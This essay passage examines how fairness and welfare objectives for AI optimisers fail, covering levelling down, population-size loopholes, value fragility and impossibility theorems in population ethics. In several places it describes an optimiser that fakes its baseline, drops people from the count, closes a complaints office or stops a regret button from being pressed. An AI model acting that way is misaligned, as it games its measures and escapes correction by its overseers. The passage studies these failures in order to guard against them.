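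The theorem also concerns true error rates, which developers have to estimate. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting shortfall for the worst-served group shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest group's sample size. The shortfall can be large if some group has very little to gain over the baseline.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests keeping the requirement that groups have equal expected utility and adding a requirement that each group reach its own baseline. The thesis presents this combination as making levelling down impossible, but the baselines prevent only losses that would take a group below them. If the baselines in the three-person example are current levels, the two requirements together mean everyone must have at least 10, which is A's current level, and no option offers that. If the baseline is 2 for each person, Levelled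 satisfies both requirements.

### Fairness among efficient options

A developer can also build in fairness by adding a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, show that this can produce inefficient models. They trained simple classifiers on three sets of US employment data, with men and women as the groups, and varied the penalty. In all three, the penalty led to models well away from the frontier of efficient models.

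Their alternative, BADR, searches only among efficient models. Let *F_a(w)* be the average error of model *w* for group *a*, and give each group a weight *λ_a*, with weights that add up to 1. The inner step trains a model for a given set of weights, and the outer step looks for the weights whose model is least unfair:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \text{Unfairness}(w_\lambda)\quad\text{where}\quad w_\lambda=\arg\min_w\sum_a\lambda_aF_a(w)$$

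If every weight is positive, the inner step can't produce an inefficient model. A model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower weighted sum, so the inner step would have chosen it. The developer can use almost any measure of unfairness in the outer step, as long as it is smooth enough for the algorithm to optimise.

Tanji and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches weights that no small adjustment would improve, though these needn't be the best weights overall. The proof requires strongly convex error functions, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point. Regularised logistic regression meets this condition, but large neural networks generally don't. The experiments use eleven datasets and seven measures of unfairness. They report that BADR scored better on the chosen measure than other efficient methods, with no loss of accuracy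 on test data.

Efficiency is a weak requirement, though, since one of the efficient methods in their comparison trains the model on a single group and ignores the rest. The choice of error measure also matters. Logistic regression scores the estimated risks, but in the cancer example the hospital closed the gap by withdrawing ten flags, without changing any estimates. An efficiency constraint on the estimates would therefore not detect the six missed cancers.

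Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, use an efficiency constraint to decide which coal-fired power plants should get scrubbers, which remove at least 90 per cent of a plant's sulphur dioxide. Wind carries the pollution to distant communities, so one scrubber can affect rich and poor areas at once. The method divides communities into high-poverty and low-poverty groups. It then looks for policies within a cost limit that are Pareto efficient for the two groups, and picks the one with the smallest difference in welfare between the groups.

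A made-up example shows why the constraint is needed. A scrubber at plant 1 would prevent ten deaths in richer areas and two in poorer ones, a scrubber at plant 2 would prevent four and five, and the budget covers one scrubber. An optimiser that minimised only the difference in deaths prevented would install neither, because the difference would then be zero. The efficiency constraint rules that out, so the optimiser picks plant 2, where the difference is one death rather than eight. If the budget covered both scrubbers, the constraint would require both, even though the difference would rise to seven.

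Kim and colleagues prove that their policy is on the efficient frontier with high probability, and that the loss from limited data shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of communities. They assume that a scrubber's effect on death rates is proportional to a community's exposure, and that the data include everything that influences both exposure and deaths. They apply the method to records of 2,213,471 people insured by Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

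They also connect efficiency with the medical rule "first do no harm", but an efficient option can still harm people. Transfer, for example, is efficient but leaves A and B worse off than the Status quo. This matters less for scrubbers, because cleaner air in one community doesn't damage health in another.

### Errors in the frontier

An efficiency constraint needs no floor or baseline, but the software has to identify which options are efficient. A missing option may do little harm. For example, if Transfer and Growth are missing from its list but doing nothing is included, the software will choose the Status quo.

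Measurement errors can be much worse. Suppose C can't rise above 2, but a noisy estimate puts C at 2.01 under Levelled. Levelled then looks efficient because it seems slightly better for C than the Status quo, and the optimiser chooses it because its estimated gap is only 0.01. A and B lose fourteen points between them because of an error of a hundredth of a point. The designer can reduce this risk by ignoring any gain smaller than the likely error in the estimates, but someone then has to estimate that error, and real gains for C that are smaller than the margin will also be ignored.

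### An optimiser that moves the baseline

Han and colleagues require someone to fix the baseline in advance, so that it isn't a product of the optimisation. That is easy when a developer trains a model once on an old survey, but much harder when a system acts on the world for years and its own decisions affect the baseline.

A worse baseline makes the same result look better. Suppose a group's error is 40 and the lowest possible error is 20. The group has received a third of its possible improvement if the baseline error is 50, but three-quarters if the baseline is 100. An optimiser that could raise the recorded baseline from 50 to 100 would make the group seem well served without helping anyone in it. It could then also let the group's error rise a long way without breaking the no-harm rule.

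The optimiser may not need to falsify anything. Suppose the rule is that each year it must not leave anyone below the level at which it finds them. If A has an accident and falls from 10 to 6, A's baseline for the next year is 6. Treating A would widen the gap, so the optimiser leaves A untreated. If A and B have enough bad luck, all three people could end up at 2 without the optimiser ever breaking the rule.

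A baseline fixed on a particular date avoids this, but it goes out of date. Once people have reached Growth, a baseline still set at the Status quo lets the optimiser undo everybody's gains, including C's, to reduce the gap from 16 to 8. If the designer instead raised the baseline whenever someone gained, the optimiser could never reverse a gain for A, which would give it a further reason to prevent one.

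The designer could also compare each outcome with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. If the system forecasts the baseline itself, a pessimistic forecast gives it more freedom. Even an honest forecast may give little protection after ten years. If hospitals have come to depend on the system by then, switching it off would be a disaster, and almost any outcome would look good by comparison.

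Efficiency constraints have a similar problem, because an optimiser can change which options are feasible. If it first destroys whatever makes Transfer, Growth and the Status quo possible, Levelled becomes efficient. A rule that checks one step at a time might miss this. The designer should apply the constraint to the whole plan, using the options that were open at the start. Someone outside the system should record those options and any baseline before the optimiser acts. An absolute floor is harder to manipulate because it doesn't refer to any other outcome, but the optimiser could still alter the records of who has fallen below it.

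## Reaching equality by changing who is counted

The welfare functions, floors and baselines described so far all assume that A, B and C appear in every outcome. But a system that runs hospitals or sets family policy can change how many people there are. Arrhenius (2013) points out in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* that economists developed the standard inequality measures by comparing populations of the same size, even though many health policies prevent deaths and affect decisions about having children.

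### A death that improves the score

Suppose C dies in the Status quo and nothing changes for A and B, so the wellbeing levels go from (10, 8, 2) to (10, 8). Total wellbeing falls from 20 to 18, but the Gini coefficient also falls, from about 0.27 to 0.06, the average rises from 6.7 to 9, and the lowest level rises from 2 to 8. An optimiser that pursues equality, average abundance or maximin will therefore count C's death as an improvement.

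Combining equality with wellbeing doesn't necessarily stop an objective from rewarding C's death. When C dies, Sen's function, the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini, rises from 4.9 to 8.5, and the AI Economist's objective rises from 12 to 16. With three people, total wellbeing minus *w* times the sum of the gaps never rewards levelling down if *w* is below 0.5, but it rewards C's death if *w* is above one-seventh.

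A loss to someone who stays in the formula never increases the value of these functions. C's death removes C's term from the formula, so the loss isn't counted.

An optimiser that maximises the average wouldn't stop at C. With C gone, the average is 9 and B, at 8, is below it, so B's death would raise the average again. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism can't avoid "recommending the death of all those below the social mean".

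### One survivor, or nobody

The table below shows how several scores change as people disappear from the Status quo. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher is better in the rest.

| Measure | A, B and C | A and B | A alone | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 8 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| Gini | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0 | undefined |
| Sum of 1/*u*² | 0.276 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 9 | 10 | undefined |
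| Lowest level | 2 | 8 | 10 | infinite, by convention |
| Product | 160 | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0 |

A single survivor is perfectly equal, having nobody to be unequal to.

The result for the sum of 1/*u*² surprised me most, because it is one of the safer objectives when the population is fixed. The optimiser is trying to minimise the sum and every living person adds to it, so an empty world scores best. A designer could instead maximise the sum of 1 − 1/*u*². For three people who are certain to exist, this adds 3 to every option's score and leaves the ranking the same. When the number of people can change, adding a person with *u* above 1 improves the score, and adding a person with *u* below 1 worsens it. A designer who picked the formula for a fixed population could easily set that threshold by accident.

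Whether the product is safer depends on the unit of measurement. If we divide every level by ten, the Status quo becomes (1, 0.8, 0.2), and C's death raises the product from 0.16 to 0.8.

Several measures require dividing by zero when the world is empty, and the result depends on the software. Many programs return a special value meaning "not a number", and any test of whether this value is worse than another returns false. A search that discards an option only when its score is worse would therefore keep the empty world. Mathematicians usually define the lowest number in an empty list as infinity, and a maximin program that used this definition would rank extinction above everything else.

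### Keeping the dead in the sum

Economists have met a version of this problem in poverty statistics. If four people in ten are poor and one of those four dies, the poverty rate drops from 40 to 33 per cent. Kanbur and Mukherjee show that more refined measures, which account for the depth of poverty, have the same fault. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2013), in *Measuring poverty without the Mortality Paradox*, describe the general pattern that measured poverty is lower when the poor have worse survival conditions. According to a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract, using such measures implicitly treats death as preferable to poverty. *Too Young to Die* estimates that leaving out premature deaths understated total global deprivation by at least 30 per cent in 2014.

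The obvious fix is to keep dead people in the calculation. Kanbur and Mukherjee do this by choosing a normal length of life, such as 80 years, and counting everyone who would still be alive if they had lived that long. Suppose a society always has one poor person and one rich person. The poor live for 40 years and the rich for 80, and a new person replaces each one who dies. Half of the living are poor, but the count also includes a poor person who died early, so two of the three people counted are poor.

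In the three-person example, we can keep C on the list after death, at a level of zero. The levels then change from (10, 8, 2) to (10, 8, 0). The Gini rises to 0.37, the average falls to 6 and the lowest level falls to 0, so C's death now worsens every measure it seemed to improve.

This works well for a fixed list of people, but some difficulties remain. If all three die, the largest gap is zero, so an optimiser that minimises it still ranks that outcome level with everyone flourishing equally, as it did with Ruin. Maximin's indifference to A and B when nobody can help C also becomes more dangerous, because once C has died of an untreatable illness, maximin gives the optimiser no reason to keep A and B alive.

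A score of zero for death can also be too high. If C's level were −3, death would raise it to 0 and narrow the largest gap from 13 to 10. Most of us would want C to decide whether death is better than such a life, but the formula counts death as an improvement whatever C thinks.

Everybody dies eventually, so a list of current wellbeing levels would fill with zeros even if the optimiser worked perfectly. Scoring whole lives makes more sense. If someone dies at 30, the wellbeing of those thirty years still counts, and the score reflects the loss of the years that would have followed.

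Poverty researchers face similar choices. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* asks whether to assign an income to everyone who died early or only to the poor, and whether that income should be the one they had in life or a lower one that reflects how much they lost by dying. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2018), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, found in data from 11 European economies that the effect of counting people who died early depends partly on the income assigned to them. Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that changing the normal lifespan from 80 to 70 years can change which population ranks as poorer. They also call the choice of whom to include "deeply normative", and ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should count towards poverty today.

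### People who may never be born

We can keep counting people who have died because we know who they are, but we have no list of the people who might be born. It also isn't clear that a person who never exists has lost anything.

Suppose the software lists a thousand possible people. Ten exist, all at the same level above zero, and the software records the rest at zero. The Gini coefficient is 0.99. It falls whenever the optimiser creates another person at the same level as the ten, however low that level is, so the optimiser has a reason to create everyone on the list. The maximin score stays at zero until every possible person exists.

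Leaving possible people off the list has the opposite effect. Suppose the optimiser has chosen Transfer, (7, 6, 5), and a fourth person could be born and live at 4 without affecting anybody else. The birth would raise the Gini from 0.07 to 0.11, lower the average from 6 to 5.5 and lower the minimum from 5 to 4. An optimiser with any of the three objectives would prevent it, even if the person would be glad to have a life at 4.

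Philosophers disagree about whether such a birth makes the world worse. Arrhenius quotes Parfit's view that inequality doesn't make the outcome worse if it arises from merely adding people whose lives are worth living. Others think the inequality does make the outcome worse in one respect. Maximising total wellbeing would favour the birth, but it would also favour an enormous population of barely happy people over a smaller and much happier one. Impossibility theorems in population ethics show that no principle can satisfy every condition people find attractive here.

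### Negative and positive egalitarianism

On the usual view, called negative egalitarianism, inequality between people is bad and equality between them is neither good nor bad. If we consider only equality and leave total wellbeing aside, removing a person can then never make things worse, because it can remove unequal pairs but never add them. A population whose members are all equally well off, a lone survivor and an empty world all tie for best, since none of them contains any inequality.

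Arrhenius proposes positive egalitarianism, the view that unequal relations are bad and equal relations are good in themselves. His main example starts with two people at 10 and 20 and adds 998 more at 20. The number of unequal pairs rises from 1 to 999, so a negative egalitarian who adds up the gaps must say things have become much worse. But the number of equal pairs rises from 0 to 498,501, and Arrhenius finds it natural to say that the larger population is better from an egalitarian point of view.

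The Gini coefficient is consistent with his view in this case, falling from 0.17 to 0.0005, but he thinks it gives equal pairs too much weight. Adding just one person at 20 lowers it from 0.17 to 0.13, even though the person at 10 is now behind two people instead of one. An optimiser could exploit this. In the Status quo, creating one more person at 10 would lower the Gini from 0.27 to 0.22 without benefiting C.

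We can write a simple version of positive egalitarianism as

$$E=b\times(\text{number of equal pairs})-\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

where *b* is the value of one equal pair. With *n* people at the same level there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 equal pairs, so Levelled scores 3*b*, two survivors at 2 score *b*, and one survivor or none scores zero. The formula therefore gives an optimiser a reason not to empty a world where people are already equal. It doesn't protect C in the Status quo, which contains no equal pairs. C's death there still raises the score, from −16 to −2.

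### Equal misery and very large populations

*Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* (2019) raises two objections to positive egalitarianism, the view that equal relations are good. First, the view implies that it is in one way good to create people with equally horrible lives that are not worth living. Second, it implies that for any large population of equal and very satisfied people, a much larger population of people who are equal but far worse off would be better.

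Defenders can answer the objection about horrible lives by counting equality as good only between people whose lives are worth living. They might say this isn't an arbitrary exception, because egalitarian value never applied below zero. But then there would be no egalitarian reason to favour a change from (−10, −2) to (−2, −2), even though the worse-off person gains eight points and becomes equal to the other. The article describes this implication as deeply implausible.

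Another reply is to accept the implication. Arrhenius notes that adding miserable people might be better in one respect without being better overall, and he doesn't find the levelling-down objection, which has the same structure, very persuasive. This seems to me defensible as a claim about value, but it is risky in the objective of an optimiser that can add people. Suppose the score is total wellbeing plus 0.00001 for each pair of equally well-off people. Two million people at −9 each have a total wellbeing of −18 million, but their roughly two trillion equal pairs add about 20 million. The optimiser would therefore create them rather than leave the world empty.

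The article also considers a "levelling out" counter-objection. Negative egalitarians have their own awkward implication to accept, that an unequal world becomes better in one respect when its inhabitants disappear. They too can reply that it isn't better overall, so neither side gains much.

The objection about large populations applies even when one population is only slightly larger than the other. If every equal pair counts the same, 1,001 people at welfare level 1 have more egalitarian value than 1,000 people at level 100. The article considers two ways to avoid this. One is to cap the total value of equal relations. Once a population is near the cap, further equal pairs add almost nothing, while unequal pairs still count in full. In a world of billions, the view would therefore have much the same implications as negative egalitarianism and would again favour removing the worst-off.

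The other option is to make the value of equality depend on how well people live. The simplest version multiplies the value of each equal pair by its members' level of wellbeing, but a large enough population at a low level still comes out ahead. About 10,000 people at level 1 would beat 1,000 people at level 100, although their total wellbeing is only a tenth as high. A defender could also cap the value of equality at low levels, so that no number of poor but equal lives outweighs enough good ones. This blocks the conclusion, but only by building concern for wellbeing into what was supposed to be a measure of equality. According to the article, both the cap and the dependence on wellbeing are worse than the problem they are meant to solve.

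### Moving people out of the count

An optimiser can also get these scores without killing anyone or preventing a birth. If C is alive but absent when someone takes the measurements, the data are again (10, 8).

Schools in Florida seem to have done something like this after the state introduced high-stakes tests. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students and both had test scores from the year before. Schools tended to punish the lower-scoring student more harshly throughout the year, but the difference grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the tests. According to Education Week (2006), the data covered 504 schools over four years, and suspensions averaged 2.35 days for lower-achieving students and 1.91 days for the others. The University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to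 raise test scores, study shows* (2006) describes the purpose as keeping the worst students from taking the test.

The evidence for this is fairly strong, even if nobody has admitted to it. Comparing two students involved in the same incident controls for many differences between schools, and it is hard to see why low scorers would deserve longer suspensions only in tested grades and only at test time.

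A spokeswoman for the state replied that the tactic would no longer help, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. I'm not sure that follows, because a school's average still improves if a weak student takes the test one year and misses it the next. The new rule removes this advantage only if the state compares the same students in both years and accounts for those who are missing.

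Moving people across a boundary also works. Suppose A, B and C live in one town, and a neighbouring town has two residents at 1. If C moves there and everyone's wellbeing stays the same, the average rises from 6.7 to 9 in the first town and from 1 to 1.3 in the second. If each town had its own optimiser, both would report progress. A system that knows the census date could also manipulate the timing by lending C enough to catch up with B and collecting the debt the following week.

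Missing people can be handled in much the same way as people who have died. As with a baseline, someone outside the system should draw up the list of people to count in advance, keep everyone on it, and give a low score to anyone who can't be found. That way, the optimiser can never improve its score by losing track of people. But a fixed list gives no weight to anyone born after it was drawn up. If people born later are added, the optimiser can again improve its score by influencing who is born.

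## Stating fairness, abundance and life in one goal

A fixed list of people closes only one loophole, so a designer may prefer to ask for fairness, abundance and life together. But an optimiser needs a single ranking of outcomes, so the designer still has to decide how to combine the three goals and what each word means.

### Weighted sums

The most common method adds the goals together with weights. If *T* is total wellbeing and *R* is the largest gap, the score is

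$$W=T-\lambda R$$

where *λ* is how many points of total wellbeing the designer would give up to narrow the gap by one.

| *λ* | Status quo | Transfer | Growth | Levelled | Ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | −36 | 4 | −76 | 6 | 3 |

Growth scores highest while *λ* is below about 1.29, Transfer from there up to 6, and Levelled above 6. If Transfer becomes infeasible, the threshold for Levelled drops from 6 to 1.875. At *λ* = 2, for example, Levelled then scores 6 points against 4 for both Growth and the Status quo. If C's illness rules out Growth as well, the threshold drops to 1.75.

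Some weights are safe whatever the options are. Giving the best-off person one more point adds 1 to the total and 1 to the gap, so with *λ* at 1 or below the score never falls when that person gains. Unfortunately, all of those weights pick Growth from the original five options. No value of *λ* both picks Transfer here and is safe everywhere. (The prioritarian sum with *p* = 3 manages both, so the trouble comes from subtracting a gap and not from caring about C.)

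The weight also depends on how the designer measures abundance. If the designer uses average wellbeing instead of the total, both thresholds fall to a third of their old values, about 0.43 and 2. Making that switch while leaving *λ* at 3 would move the optimiser from Transfer to Levelled, even though the fairness term is unchanged.

### Products, strict orders and constraints

Multiplying the goals, as Sen's function does, avoids this last difficulty. If there are three people, using the total instead of the average triples every score, so the ranking stays the same.

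But a designer who wants more weight on fairness has to raise the equality factor, one minus the Gini coefficient, to a power *k*:

$$W=T\,(1-G)^k$$

The thresholds then reappear as values of the exponent *k*. Growth wins until *k* is about 2.5, Transfer wins until about 14, and Levelled wins after that. Without Transfer, Levelled wins once *k* passes about 5.1. For three people, the product is safe with every set of options only if *k* is at most 1.5, and Growth wins again at those values.

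A product is also zero whenever any one of its factors is zero. Suppose the designer adds a factor for life that drops to zero if anybody dies. After the first unavoidable death, every outcome scores zero, and the optimiser has no reason to look after the survivors.

A strict priority order needs no weights. The optimiser compares outcomes on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. If equality comes first and the total second, Levelled and Ruin tie because neither has a gap, and Levelled wins because its total is 6 and Ruin's is 3. Transfer has a gap, so it would lose to both however large its total.

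If the total comes first, the optimiser chooses Growth, and equality matters only between options with exactly the same total. An option of (12, 12, 11.99) would lose to Growth because its total is a hundredth of a point lower. Putting life first might be the most extreme order. Nearly everything people do carries some risk of death, so the optimiser could always find another tiny risk to remove, and it might close every road before it considered how anyone lived.

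The remaining method maximises one goal and turns the others into constraints. Suppose the optimiser maximises the total and must keep the largest gap within a limit:

| Limit on the gap | Choice |
|---|---|
| 16 or more | Growth |
| 8 to just under 16 | Status quo |
| 2 to just under 8 | Transfer |
| Below 2 | Levelled |

Tightening the limit from 16 to 15 makes all three people worse off. No value of *λ* would have led to the Status quo, because Growth or Transfer always scores higher. A constraint is easier to explain to the public than a weight, and an inspector can check it, but small changes in the limit can have large effects.

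### What "life" and "abundance" might mean

Fairness needs a quantity, a set of people and a period before software can score it. The other two words are no clearer. Here are three readings of each, with something an optimiser might do if it took that reading as its goal:

| Word | Reading | A perverse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Kill nobody | C dies of a treatable illness while the optimiser does nothing |
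| Life | As many people as possible | Billions of new people have lives barely worth living |
| Life | Lives as long as possible | Machines keep dying patients alive against their wishes |
| Abundance | Highest total | (37, 0, 0) replaces Growth |
| Abundance | Highest average | Ten tortured people join the world in place of a thousand happy ones |
| Abundance | Highest minimum | A and B give up everything above C's level so that C gains a hundredth of a point |

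In the case of the tortured people, suppose 1,000 people have a welfare level of 100 and the optimiser must choose between two groups of newcomers. Adding 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding ten tortured people at −100 lowers it only to about 98.

Combining the readings blocks some of these outcomes. A rule against killing stops an optimiser from raising the average by killing C, but it doesn't stop the optimiser from raising it by preventing births.

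Other combinations give worse results. Suppose fairness means a gap of zero, life means the number of people, and abundance means total wellbeing. Ten billion people at 0.01 each have a total of 100 million, while a million people at 90 each have a total of 90 million. Everyone in the larger population is nearly destitute, but it is perfectly equal and has the higher total, so it ranks higher under any of the four methods that uses these three measures.

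### The burning building

At this point a designer usually starts adding clauses to the goal. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why the list grows so long, using a main example that doesn't involve AI. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

The essay describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome happens. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process speech, so he points its scanner at her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

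The device also has a regret button as a safeguard, and it almost always resets any timeline in which somebody presses the button. This means the device also optimises for the button not being pressed, and a burning beam falls on the owner before he can reach it. Someone who told an optimiser to make people equal and to avoid complaints would run the same risk, since the optimiser could avoid complaints by closing the complaints office.

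If the owner rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could rule that out too, but each new clause records only one judgement about one outcome, and he cares about more than he could list. He wants his mother alive, uninjured and not traumatised. He would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. Yudkowsky grants that all these judgements have a finite description, but not that it is short, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

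The failures of equality fit this pattern rather well. "Make people equal" has to be qualified with "without making anyone worse off", then "and without preventing anyone's gains", and then "and without changing who counts", with each clause added to address a failure that somebody had already thought of.

The claim in Yudkowsky's essay concerns how much information a goal must contain. In a note added in 2024, he objects to readers who take it as a claim that machines could never understand what people value. A capable system might understand that nobody wanted Levelled and still choose it, because Levelled scores highest on its objective.

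Yudkowsky's more exact claim, in *Complexity of value*, is that an AI's preferences would need to contain a large amount of data if it had to do the right things without any further information from people. This does not rule out a short goal that refers to people and has the system learn the rest from them.

The story is persuasive partly because the Outcome Pump can do anything physics allows. A hospital scheduling program can't blow up a building. It has far fewer ways to satisfy a badly worded goal, and its designers may be able to list most of them.

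### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He gives examples of minds with nearly complete human values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience for ever. Another values the feeling of discovery or friendship but not the real thing, so it produces only the feelings. A third, which may not be possible, makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He claims that there is more than one value whose absence alone would remove almost all of the future's worth, but not that this is true of every value.

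This challenges a goal that consists only of fairness, abundance and life. Suppose A, B and C each have a wellbeing of 100 and live for a very long time, repeating the same pleasant afternoon without noticing the repetition. That future scores very well on all three aims if the wellbeing scale measures pleasure. Anyone who finds it bleak cares about something the goal leaves out.

### Small errors and large ones

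The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written several essays on whether a small error in stated values would lose most of what people care about. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the best formal argument he has seen for it, which extends the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The argument is that once a powerful optimiser has searched far beyond the familiar options, the option that scores highest on the wrong measure may be no better, by the right measure, than one picked at random. Carlsmith says that this isn't airtight, and that somebody needs to explain when and why the two measures diverge.

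He also passes on a point from the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular kinds of "slightly different". Each one deletes a whole value. That is a much bigger change than getting a weight wrong, and the three-person example shows how much bigger. Suppose the right weight on the gap is 5.9 and the designer writes 6.1. The optimiser picks Levelled instead of Transfer and the total drops from 18 to 6, which looks like a disaster. By the right score, though, Transfer is worth 6.2 and Levelled 6, so the error costs 0.2. (A designer who finds that absurd has discovered that 5.9 was never the right weight.)

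More generally, if the weight is wrong by *δ*, the loss by the right score is at most

$$\delta\times|R_1-R_2|$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the largest gaps in the best option and the chosen one. Leaving the total out altogether has no such protection. If the right weight is 2, Transfer is worth 14, and an optimiser that sees only the gap may choose Ruin, which is worth 3.

The bound is less reassuring when the optimiser can produce a wider range of gaps. In the three-person example, no two gaps differ by more than 16. If feasible gaps could differ by a million, an error of 0.2 in the weight could lead to a loss of up to 200,000 points.

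*On the fragility of values* considers what happens when a wrong goal is added to a right one. If the wrong goal can change the score by only one point, the optimiser will never give up more than one point of the right goal for it, so the result is still good when one point matters little. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is still defining them, but reasonably robust once they are spelled out in full. That seems right, but defining them is the hard part, and "fairness, abundance and life" is not yet a full definition.

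Carlsmith also objects that the argument may prove too much, because it applies to any difference in values, however small, including differences between human beings. Some of Carlsmith's friends accept a future of repeated bliss or of experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they had enough power, and two people with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each destroy nearly everything the other values. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would do much better than that, even with such power, though one could instead accept the argument and trust nobody but oneself. Carlsmith also thinks that much of the danger in these scenarios comes from giving any single agent sole control. People with different values live together now partly because none of them can impose a complete plan on the rest.

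In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which gives his latest view, Carlsmith broadly accepts that optimising extremely hard for a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a world with almost no value by human standards. But he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions safely, and that such systems can tolerate more error because they use their values mainly to reject bad actions. Similarly, a program with a somewhat odd concept of a cat can still recognise most cats in pictures, though the oddness would matter much more if the program searched for the most cat-like image possible.

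A rule that rejects any plan in which people lose heavily and nobody gains can reject Levelled, where A loses eight points out of ten, without an exact scale of wellbeing. Maximising fairness would require the scale to be accurate even for outcomes that nobody has examined.

Carlsmith admits that some standard worries remain even with a filter. A system that also has long-term goals may look for the nearest plan that the filter allows. If its goal is equality, it could satisfy the filter just described by giving C a token gain. He also says that relying on strange motivations in systems smarter than people seems extremely dangerous. He wants more rigorous arguments about how fragile these filters are. For now, his case rests on an analogy and on the fairly good behaviour of existing models in unfamiliar situations.

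### A theorem about populations

So far the difficulty has been to write down everything that matters. Arrhenius has proved that, where the number of people can change, some of the things that seem to matter contradict one another. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes several of his results informally. One of the simplest involves four conditions on what makes one population better than another:

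1. **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone is equal and very well off is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive wellbeing.
2. **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone better off and also adding people with positive wellbeing doesn't make a population worse.
3. **Inequality Aversion.** If a well-off group lives alongside a large enough badly-off group, it would be at least as good for all of them to be equal at a given level in between.
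4. **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equal and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Each of these sounds modest. To see the conflict, let the excellent population in the Quality condition be 1,000 people at 100.

If we raise those 1,000 people to 101 and add a million people at 1, then by Dominance Addition the result is no worse than what we started with.

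Now put all 1,001,000 people at 2. The total rises from 1,101,000 to 2,002,000, the average rises from about 1.1 to 2, and the inequality disappears. Inequality Aversion says that this is at least as good once the badly-off group is large enough. (If a million isn't enough, use a larger number.)

Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is then an improvement by Egalitarian Dominance, so 1,001,000 people at 3 are better than the original 1,000 people at 100. But 3 is a very low level on this scale, so by Quality the original population is at least as good as the one at 3. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

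Every objective in this area therefore breaks at least one condition. Maximising total wellbeing breaks Quality, because enough people at 3 will outweigh any fixed number at 100, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average or the minimum breaks Dominance Addition, because the million newcomers at 1 lower both figures. Minimising the gap breaks Egalitarian Dominance even with three people, because it ranks Levelled and Ruin equally. So at least part of the problem with "abundance" would have remained however carefully the goal was worded.

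### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective in the strict mathematical sense, meaning one that ranks every pair of outcomes. His examples include medical decision support, autonomous weapons and rigid bureaucracies. A program that allocates doctors' time already trades one patient's lifespan against another's quality of life or chance of having children, so he thinks the problem needs attention before AI becomes more powerful.

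One obvious response is to look for a better compromise between the competing goals. Eckersley argues that fixed exchange rates between a total and an average don't make sense. Suppose the score is total wellbeing plus 1,000 times the average:

| Population | Total | 1,000 × average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,500 people at 7 | 10,500 | 7,000 | 17,500 |
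| 10 million people at 10 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,010,000 |
| 15 million people at 7 | 105,000,000 | 7,000 | 105,007,000 |

The smaller, happier population ranks higher in the first comparison and lower in the second, although the proportions are identical. The average has become irrelevant only because the populations are larger. More elaborate schemes, such as a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote, have a version of the same problem, and Eckersley points out that the theorem applies to all of them.

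He proposes building uncertainty into the objective, for example by letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. At least two of the four steps above have to be uncertain, because if three are certain, they chain together and settle the fourth.

The other way is to give probabilities to different rankings. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four steps, so the chances of breaking each step must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be a quarter or more. Eckersley proves the general version, in which a cycle has *n* + 1 steps and at least one step has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) or more of being broken. A consistent system must therefore be at least this unsure about at least one strong moral intuition.

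A system that is uncertain about its objective still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Suppose the margin is 20 points, and the system gives a 55 per cent chance to a welfare function that favours Growth and 45 per cent to one that favours Transfer. Growth leads by only 10 points, so the system asks. It would never propose Levelled, because both functions rank Levelled below the Status quo. Uncertainty between good objectives is much safer than uncertainty that includes a bad one. If "minimise the gap" were also a candidate and the system drew its objective at random, it would sometimes level down.

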